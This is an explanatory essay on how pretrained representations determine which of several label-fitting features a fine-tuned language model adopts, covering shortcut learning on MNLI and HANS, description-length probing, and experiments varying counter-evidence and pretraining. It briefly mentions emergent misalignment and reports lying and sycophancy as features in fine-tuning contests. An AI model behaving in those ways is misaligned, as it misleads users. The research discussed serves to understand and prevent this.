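# How pretrained representations steer what a fine-tuned model learns

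## What fine-tuning data leave undecided

Developers train most language models in two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, a network learns from a huge body of general text, usually by predicting missing words or the next word. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labeled sentence pairs or examples of the replies they want. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and therefore from a particular way of encoding text. The network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activations, called the input's representation. A feature is a property of the input, such as the length of a sentence or the identity of its subject, that a model can encode and base its output on.

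A fine-tuning dataset usually fits several rules. If two features both predict the label in the training examples, a model can score well by using either, and the difference shows only later, on inputs where the two features predict different labels. How far pretraining determines which feature the model uses matters for safety because developers rely on fine-tuning to shape how models behave. It also matters because fine-tuning on one narrow harmful task can cause many other kinds of harmful behaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

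### The entailment puzzle

Much of the work on this question goes back to a failure found in BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reported the failure after fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The training data came from MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs. BERT was right 84% of the time on MNLI's own test set.

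McCoy and his co-authors then built a second test set, HANS, around pairs on which a crude shortcut fails: answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. On pairs that swap subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT's accuracy was 0%. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer".

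Probing results make it hard to believe the obvious explanation, that BERT does not encode who did what to whom. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's representation, normally with the model frozen. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave a probe BERT's vectors for a verb and a phrase belonging to it, and trained the probe to name the phrase's role. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the pusher and John is the one she pushes. The probe reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 100) of 91.3 over all roles and 93.6 on the core ones, compared with only about 75 when it used word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence.

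So the information was there before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model still answered by word overlap. BERT could still learn the better rule with additional training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of that gain could have come from memorizing sentence templates, so they repeated the experiment with certain sentence types left out of the added data. BERT still solved subject-object swaps when those were left out, but it scored 0% on passive sentences when those were left out, which suggests that it had replaced one shortcut with another for passives.

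The puzzle persists in newer models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both still fairly small, on a portion of MNLI. Both scored around 92% on MNLI, but they scored 39% and 45% on the HANS pairs without entailment, where guessing would give 50%. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports a rerun with BERT, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and about 9.5% on the overlapping pairs without entailment.

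Word overlap also strongly affects the representations themselves. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared an original sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of the original's words but changes its meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor's representation was often closer to the original's than the paraphrase's was. The effect weakened in the later layers but didn't disappear, and it remained after the training that turns such models into assistants.

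### Why the labels cannot choose

MNLI does contain some pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. Gao and colleagues' AmbiMath dataset is simpler, and all 200 of its training examples fit two different rules. Each example shows two numbers and an answer that is 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, so a model could learn either "add 2 to the first" or "subtract 2 from the second." The rules give different answers on an input such as (17, 5), where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3% of test cases and the second in 34.7%.

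When two features predict the labels equally well, the labels can't explain why a fine-tuned model favors one of them. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ has one feature and 0 if it doesn't, and define $s(x)$ the same way for a second feature. Suppose $s(x) = t(x) = y$ for every training example $x$ with label $y$. A network that computes $s$ and a network that computes $t$ then give the same output on every training example, so they have the same training loss, which is the only quantity training is designed to reduce. Adding more examples where both features match the label doesn't change this.

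When several rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever favors one of those rules over the others. This bias can come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the weights at the start of training, which pretraining sets. Even if two features would predict the labels equally well once learned, the network may learn one much sooner than the other. Once that feature predicts the labels, the loss is already small, which leaves little pressure to learn the second.

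Researchers can also choose which rule the model learns when the examples fit both. Gao and colleagues kept the same 200 examples and added training terms built from two sentences, one stating which number matters and one stating the opposite. The model then followed the intended rule in 96% to 100% of test cases, even though neither sentence appeared at test time. This worked whichever number they chose as the right one, as expected if the examples favour neither.

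### Target features, spurious features and counter-evidence

Real datasets rarely produce a perfect tie, so it helps to have terms for how close they come to one. Lovering and colleagues call a feature a target feature if it always determines the correct label, both in the training data and outside it. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In the entailment task, the target feature is entailment itself and the spurious feature is complete word overlap. Examples fall into four groups: those with both features, neither, only the target feature, or only the spurious feature. The pairs below come from MNLI and from McCoy and colleagues.

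| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment |
| Neither | You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | no entailment |
| Target only | You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn. | Severn said the people were not welcome there. | entailment |
| Spurious only | The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | no entailment |

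If the training data contain only the "both" and "neither" groups, the two features agree everywhere and the tie is exact. Spurious-only examples are the ones that penalise a model for relying on the shortcut. The counter-evidence rate is their share of the training set:

$$\text{counter-evidence rate} = \frac{\text{number of spurious-only examples}}{\text{number of training examples}}$$

Two such examples in a training set of ten make a rate of 0.2. For MNLI, the rate is less than 0.07%. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which complete overlap goes with entailment and 261 in which it does not, so overlap is right about 89% of the time when it occurs. Even the rate of 0.07% overstates the pressure on the model, because 133 of the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about the word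 "not". If half of the 30,000 added pairs contradicted the overlap shortcut, as half of HANS does, they raised the rate to roughly 3.6%.

### Measuring extractability in bits

The counter-evidence rate describes the fine-tuning data. Answering the question also requires a measure of each feature's extractability, which is how easily a model can learn the feature starting from its pretrained state. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, although it seems like the natural choice.

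A large enough probe with enough data can learn nearly anything, and its final accuracy doesn't measure how much work that took. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) showed this with ELMo, a pretrained model slightly older than BERT. Voita and Titov trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and also to predict tags they had assigned to words at random, which a probe can only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

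Their remedy is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the inputs, say BERT's representations of 1,000 sentences, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They have agreed on a type of classifier and on exactly how to train it, down to the random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, using 1 bit per label if there are two possible labels. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label takes almost no bits if the classifier confidently predicted it and many if the classifier confidently predicted a different one. Both then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has the full set.

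The total is the prequential (or online) minimum description length, MDL for short. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at examples $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S$, and $p_i$ for the classifier trained on the first $n_i$ examples, it comes to

$$\text{MDL} = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j).$$

In a simplified case, 1,000 labels are sent in two blocks. The first 100 take 1 bit each, or 100 bits in all. If the feature is easy, the classifier may have learned it from those 100 examples, and the other 900 labels may take 0.05 bits each, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 97%. The total is 100 + 45 = 145 bits. For a harder feature, the remaining labels may take 0.6 bits each, a probability of about 66%, and the total is 100 + 540 = 640 bits. With more data, the classifier might well reach perfect accuracy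 on both features, but their description lengths would still differ because they include the bits used for every label sent while the classifier was learning.

In Voita and Titov's test, the measure separated real tags from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 302. One layer up, the accuracies were less than six points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones. The method is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same block-by-block code.

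To compare two features, Lovering and colleagues divide one description length by the other. If the spurious feature costs 145 bits and the target feature 640, then

$$\frac{\text{MDL(spurious)}}{\text{MDL(target)}} = \frac{145}{640} \approx 0.23.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the target is the harder feature to extract, and a ratio above 1 means that it is the easier one. Ordinary probing freezes the pretrained model, but in their version the classifier that does the compressing is the whole network, with all its weights free to change. They therefore measure how fast the model learns a feature when it has to learn that feature alone. This is arguably closer to what one wants to know about fine-tuning, but it also makes the predictor a small fine-tuning run. A link between that run and later fine-tuning is less surprising than a link from a frozen representation would be.

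### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that pretraining steers fine-tuning has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a fine-tuned model uses whichever suitable feature was easiest to extract before fine-tuning, and no realistic set of labels will get it to use a feature that pretraining left inaccessible. In the weak version, pretraining determines how much evidence the labels must supply. The harder the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one, the higher the counter-evidence rate must be before the model adopts the target.

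Lovering and colleagues set out to test the weak hypothesis, in experiments on pairs of competing features. In their discussion, they sometimes lean towards the strong one. For example, they warn that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if the feature it needs is not already extractable enough.

The HANS experiment is already evidence against the strong thesis in its unqualified form. BERT failed completely on the swaps, but scored almost perfectly after 30,000 pairs were added to its fine-tuning data, with the same pretraining in both cases. A defender can reply that probes had already found the relevant grammatical information in BERT, so the extra data only led BERT to use a feature that pretraining had made available. A decisive counterexample would be a feature that is barely extractable after pretraining but that a model still comes to rely on after an ordinary amount of fine-tuning.

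Random variation between fine-tuning runs poses a different problem for the strong thesis. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the head, the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. In-distribution, on test pairs from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Out-of-distribution, on the HANS swaps, they ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Because the models shared the same pretraining and labels, neither can explain these differences. The scores varied less on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, and no run got more than 14% of those right. The weak thesis is compatible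 with these results if it is read as a claim about the average over many runs.

The weak thesis would be false if the counter-evidence a model needs turned out to be unrelated to the ratio of description lengths. Even a close relation would not be enough to establish it, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Some features may be easy for any network of a given design, with or without pretraining, in which case the ratio would predict the outcome even though pretraining contributed little to it. Researchers could test this by changing the pretraining and holding the fine-tuning fixed. If models with different pretraining still settle on the same feature, the weak thesis is wrong about where the preference comes from. The thesis may also hold only for some ways of fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*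 (2026) analyzes a very simple kind of network mathematically and finds conditions under which pretraining has no influence on the inductive bias.

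## Experiments with two features that predict the same labels

Lovering and colleagues tested the weak thesis, that a relatively harder target needs more counter-evidence. They first used sequences of numbers, where they could control every feature exactly, and then tested pretrained language models on English sentences.

### Number sequences

The number experiments used a small LSTM with no pretraining. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, with a yes-or-no label. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the target feature differed between four versions of the task. The description lengths below are in kilobits.

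| Target feature | MDL(spurious) | MDL(target) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs ("contains-1") | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last ("first-last") | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0 and 50% of them with spurious-only sequences, which contain a 2 but lack the target feature. In the contains-1 task, replacing 0.1% of the sequences (200) was enough to bring the network's error to zero. In the first-last task, the network failed to learn the rule even when a large share of the training data contradicted the shortcut. It did well on sequences with both features, but not on target-only sequences, which never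 occurred in training.

The contrast is sharp, but it is between one easy target and three very hard ones, with no targets of intermediate difficulty. The description lengths of the hard targets are also rough. Two of them exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without compression, which Lovering and colleagues attribute to overfitting by the classifiers they trained on the small early blocks. The LSTM had no pretraining, so whatever made a 1 easier to find than a match between the first and last numbers came from the network's design and the task itself.

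### Twenty sets of English sentences

In the language experiments, models learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target features were three rules of English. The first is that a verb must agree in number with its subject, however many words separate them. The second is that words such as "ever" need a negative or similar context, so "no girl ever played" is grammatical but "a girl ever played" is not. Under the third rule, which covers missing objects, "I know what you recognized" is grammatical but "I know that you recognized" is not.

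Lovering and colleagues paired each rule with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense, the presence of certain words, and whether the nouns are singular. In one dataset, every acceptable sentence has a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." A spurious-only sentence keeps that singular noun but breaks subject-verb agreement by using "wounds" instead of "wound". The combinations gave 20 datasets of 2,000 sentences each, and the researchers added counter-evidence at the same seven rates as before.

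They fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), T5 and GPT-2. They also trained an LSTM on GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest counter-evidence rate at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then compared that rate with the ratio of description lengths using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the datasets in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

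All five correlations were negative, as the weak thesis predicts: −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe LSTM and −0.50 for GPT-2. Even with no counter-evidence, when both features predicted the labels equally well, the models learned the target feature if it was much easier than the other, as measured by the ratio.

These correlations are over only 20 points. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT and −0.07 to −0.77 for GPT-2. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 20 datasets share three grammatical rules and aren't independent. The correlations also depend on the measure. On a summary page, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with each model's average F-score over all the rates. GPT-2's correlation then strengthens to 0.73 (positive because a higher score is better), while the GloVe LSTM's weakens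 to 0.14. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even when it trained on them alone, so its results are hard to interpret on either measure.

### Which half of the ratio does the predicting

Lovering and colleagues also report how well each of the ratio's two measurements predicts the required counter-evidence by itself. In the last column of the table, they replace description length with a similar measure of difficulty, the area under the loss curve on held-out examples.

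| Model | Ratio | Spurious feature alone | Target feature alone | Ratio, from loss curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.81 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.56 |

For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the difficulty of the shortcut alone predicts the outcome about as well as the ratio does. For BERT, the ratio has a slightly stronger correlation with the outcome (−0.82 versus −0.71), but 20 data points are too few to distinguish the two. The ratio is clearly the better predictor only for T5. The extractability of the target feature alone is a poor predictor for every model and has no predictive value for GPT-2.

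The design of the datasets probably explains much of this. Within any one model, the description lengths of the target features differ by less than a factor of ten, since all of them are versions of three grammatical rules. The description lengths of the spurious features differ by a factor of at least 15, and in two models by more than 250. The target features' description lengths therefore vary too little to predict much. So the experiment is good evidence that a model needs little counter-evidence to give up a shortcut that was hard to extract. It is much weaker evidence that making the *target* easier to extract would reduce the counter-evidence a model needs. A developer who hopes to improve fine-tuning through better pretraining would mostly be relying on that second claim.

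### The same test with rewards instead of labels

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, a reward signal scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test in this setting. They took a GPT-2 model with some earlier training on film reviews, gave it the openings of reviews with short prefixes added, and trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. A separate sentiment classifier scored the model's text. The reward was high for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't.

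In one of the six tasks, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after it. Across the tasks, the ratios of description lengths ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. With no counter-evidence in training, the average reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the ratio, as the thesis predicts. In the three tasks where the target was the harder feature, the model needed counter-evidence rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, and the order of these rates matched the order of the ratios.

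Two of the tasks serve as a control because they use the same two features with the roles swapped. One feature is a dash at the start of the prompt, and the other is an even number of spaces near the start. The model followed the dash without any counter-evidence when the dash was the target, but when the even count was the target, it needed a counter-evidence rate of 50% to get high reward on spurious-only prompts.

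That last figure is doubtful, however. At high counter-evidence rates in the even-count task, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Negative text earns reward on spurious-only prompts, so the model could have scored well on them without learning anything about the spaces. In this task, which had the hardest target, the model may therefore have stopped using either feature.

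On target-only prompts, more counter-evidence raised the reward in the rating task, as it should if the model had learned to use the rating, but not in most of the other tasks. In those tasks, the model may have learned a separate response for each of the three kinds of prompt in its training data, with no rule that covered the fourth. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, arguing that practitioners would discard such models too. That assumption is reasonable, but discarding these runs limits the finding to cases where training went well.

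They found similar patterns with a larger GPT-2 (using description lengths from the small one) and with four tasks about toxic text. In a digit task modelled on the LSTM experiment, a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, earned over 90% of the possible reward on contains-1 at a counter-evidence rate of 10%, whereas the LSTM had needed a rate of only 0.1%. The networks and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but reinforcement learning may well need more counter-evidence than training on labels.

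### Preferences that exist before pretraining

Both number experiments produced the effect in networks without pretraining. A dash is also easier for almost any text-reading network to detect than an even number of spaces. Extractability must therefore depend partly on factors other than pretraining, and work on image networks gives an idea of how much these factors can contribute.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of objects whose shape, colour and texture varied independently. They trained probes on the upper layers of networks with random weights. The probes decoded all three features well above chance, with colour the easiest, then shape, then texture. In a second experiment, they trained the networks on images in which two features predicted the label perfectly. In both designs tested, the trained networks favoured colour over shape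 and shape over texture. This order matches the one in the untrained networks, so a probe on random weights would have predicted which feature the trained networks favoured.

A network can rely on the easier of two features even when that feature predicts the label less accurately. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 bits, in which one feature needed only a simple weighted sum and the other needed a nonlinear combination of bits. The network relied mainly on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Again, the network favored the feature that was easier to decode before any training.

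These preferences also appear in the internal activations of networks that have learned both features equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, so the features never competed to predict the same label. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations across inputs.

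They then trained new classifiers on the existing representations of such networks, which makes the experiment a small model of pretraining followed by head-only training. The new label depended on both features equally. When each feature was only weakly related to the label, the classifiers relied on the two about equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one, so a feature can be fully learned in the first stage and still be used less in the second.

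Some of this bias depends on the first stage of training. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap between them narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less of the representation than equally difficult features present in 50%. Both results suggest ways pretraining data could shift extractability. The bias also has exceptions. ResNets, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour first, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature at the end of training.

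### How much of extractability comes from pretraining

The obvious control for the language models would be to measure each feature's description length from both the pretrained weights and random ones. If the lengths from random weights predicted the outcome equally well, pretraining would explain little of it. Lovering and colleagues did not include that comparison, but their data give two conflicting hints about its likely result.

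Some shortcuts were relatively hard to extract for every model. In the datasets on missing objects, the shortcut based on singular nouns was among the hardest spurious features for all five models, including the LSTM, whose only pretraining was in its word vectors, as one would expect if the difficulty lay mostly in the task. BERT and T5 learned all 20 target features when trained on them alone, while the LSTM learned only 11. Pretraining on whole sentences is the obvious candidate explanation for why the larger models learned grammatical structure much more easily, but they also differ from the LSTM in size and design.

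Prompting can reveal a model's preference between features without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts whose worked examples fitted more than one feature and found clear preferences among the features. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so these preferences were already there. The paper left open how they arise from pretraining.

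Whether a network's design alone can make a feature easy to find probably depends on the feature. The design may be enough for a dash or a single number, but it can't be enough for a fact about the world, such as which continent a city is in, unless the spelling of the city's name indicates the continent.

### Does one learning run simply predict another?

A more basic objection to the grammar results concerns how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. They trained the whole network, so the predictor and the outcome both come from training runs that start from the same weights and use sentences from the same templates. A correlation between the two could mean only that a network that learns something quickly in one run also learns it quickly in the next.

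The overlap is especially close for the target feature. Target-only sentences were often difficult to construct in English, so the researchers measured the target's description length by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious feature. Counter-evidence forces a model to make this same distinction during fine-tuning.

The objection is weaker for the spurious feature. Its description length is measured by separating spurious-only sentences from sentences with neither feature, and those two groups have the same label in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning never trains the model to tell them apart. Since most of the predictive power comes from the spurious feature, circularity can't explain the whole result. It also isn't true by definition that the feature learned faster on its own will still be learned faster when both features predict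 the same label.

Description length still doesn't show why a model learns a feature quickly. A low value may reflect how the pretrained weights already encode the feature, or how readily gradient descent builds a detector for it. One proposal for testing whether extractability is the cause is to first train a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make grammatical features more extractable, and then fine-tune it as before.

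Probing a frozen model avoids part of the problem, because it measures the representation before fine-tuning changes it. The best recent test of this kind is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which covers eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. For each relation, Mehri and Schütze replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on examples such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested it on places left out of the training data. A model that had connected the new labels with continents should answer "crab" for Munich.

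Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answer, here the continent, from the frozen model's representation of the place name. The probe's accuracy predicted how well the fine-tuned model would do on new places, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations in every model. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for that ability, how often the names occur in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

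The fine-tuned models' errors support the same conclusion. If a model labeled Munich "zebra", for example, Mehri and Schütze translated the label back to Asia and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three top answers for Munich. The probe's top answers included 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% after they shuffled the wrong answers at random. The pretrained model's own top answers included 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Both gains are modest in absolute terms, and most errors match neither set of top answers.

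This largely answers the circularity objection, and because the features are facts about the world, pretraining must have supplied most of what the probe reads. The test is slightly different, though, because no second feature predicts the same labels. The model's alternative is to memorise each place separately, and every model did reach perfect accuracy on its training examples. The result is also still a correlation across relations, so something else about a relation could make it both easy for a probe to read and easy to generalise from.

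### Contests in newer language models

BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) are much smaller than current models, and newer work on shortcuts often leaves out extractability. For example, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three fine-tuning methods with spurious correlations in either 10% or 90% of the data. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level, and no method was best in every case. Differences in extractability might explain the exceptions, but the study did not measure them.

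The closest thing to a modern replication is *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 project carried out partly by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It compared 37 text features in pairs, running 1,326 tests, mostly in Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the model learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, with no training examples showing which of the two features mattered. When it was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language and ignored the code.

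The project gave each feature a strength score so that the difference between two scores predicts the winner. In full fine-tuning, these predictions were right for 92.4% of the pairs held out when the scores were fitted. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest features, although harmfulness was more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters.

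To link the contest outcomes to pretraining, the project compared the strength scores, which come only from the contests, with how far each feature shifts the model's activations before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the shift and fine-tuning strength was 0.63 when the shift was averaged over the whole passage, and 0.85 at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This supports the weak thesis in a newer model and with a predictor that involves no training.

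However, the same data suggest that a single number can't capture a feature's extractability. Linear probes trained on the passage alone also consistently favoured certain features, but often not the ones that fine-tuning favoured, and the features' strengths under the two methods were only weakly correlated. A frozen probe can therefore be a good guide in one setting, as it was for Mehri and Schütze, and a poor one in another. A fixed score for each feature also can't explain why the result depended on how the features were paired. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

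The project's author rates its rigour as modest, thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. One of the less expected findings is that the wording of the prompt can change which feature the fine-tuned model favours. When the prompt named the feature the model had favoured less and asked it to classify by that feature, fine-tuning shifted the model towards it in most cases, with the same pretrained weights, passages and labels.

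## Experiments that change the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning the same

Extractability predicts fairly well which feature a fine-tuned model will use, but this correlation can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the network's design. Changing only the pretraining is a more direct test. Researchers have varied the amount of pretraining text, its content, and the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

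### More text and a stronger preference for grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining text in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and selected three models at each size. They added RoBERTa-base, the public version, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words, and fine-tuned all 13 models on 20 tasks. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, and both features match the label in every training sentence.

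In one task, the linguistic feature is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the surface feature is the word "the". The sentence "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has both features and is labeled 1. "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" has neither, since its "-ing" verb is in a subordinate clause and it doesn't contain "the", and is labeled 0. The other linguistic features are an adjective, an irregular past-tense verb, and a construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The other surface features are title case, sentence length, "the" as the first word, and "the" occurring before "a".

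Every test sentence has only one of the two features, so it reveals which rule the model learned. Warstadt and colleagues summarise the answers in a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic feature:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of sentences with the linguistic feature that the model labels 1 and 0, respectively, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the same counts for sentences without it. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. A model that follows the linguistic feature in 75% of cases, with its errors spread evenly over the two labels, scores 0.5.

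A model's preference between two features is informative only if the model can learn both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran control experiments in which they fine-tuned each model on each feature alone and tested it on sentences built from new templates. Most models scored close to the maximum on most features. The exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on the adjective task and the "eager to sleep" task. The researchers left out every combination of model and feature that failed its control.

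Even after that filtering, the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface feature when both features fitted the labels. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic feature at all regularly, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. When the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature instead.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. Half of these have only the surface feature and half have only the linguistic feature, so the counter-evidence rate is about half the percentage replaced.

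| Pretraining text | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | close to 0% |

The weak thesis predicts this pattern when pretraining is what varies. In the task that sets irregular verbs against title case, for example, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words learned the verb rule reliably only when such sentences made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 sentences out of 10,000. The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models favoured grammar over sentence length without seeing any such sentences, but it was very hard to get them to favour it over title case.

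The models at both ends of the scale differ from the rest in more than the amount of pretraining data. Those trained on 1 million words are smaller than the others (45 million parameters against 125 million), and RoBERTa-base is a single model whose pretraining also included news and web text. The models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words are the same size and use the same source of text, though some of their training settings differ. The shift between them is real but modest.

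Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model linguistic features early, but teaches it to prefer them only much later. Their evidence for early learning comes from control experiments that measure final accuracy after fine-tuning on thousands of unambiguous sentences, not description length. A model pretrained on 10 million words and RoBERTa-base might both learn the "-ing" rule perfectly, but one could need many more examples. In that case, further pretraining may have just kept making linguistic features easier to extract, without separately teaching the models to prefer them. Description lengths for the same 13 models would help distinguish these explanations.

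Warstadt and colleagues dropped a task on whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms because every model except RoBERTa-base failed to learn it, even from unambiguous labels. This result is closer to what the strong thesis claims, since an ordinary fine-tuning set failed to teach the feature to models with too little pretraining.

### Changing what the text contains

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, changed the content of the pretraining text. They started with 25 BERT models and, keeping each one frozen, trained a small classifier on top of it to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They tested the classifiers on sentences about 60 occupations and measured the correlation between each model's gender bias across occupations and the gender balance in US employment statistics. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two did not match.

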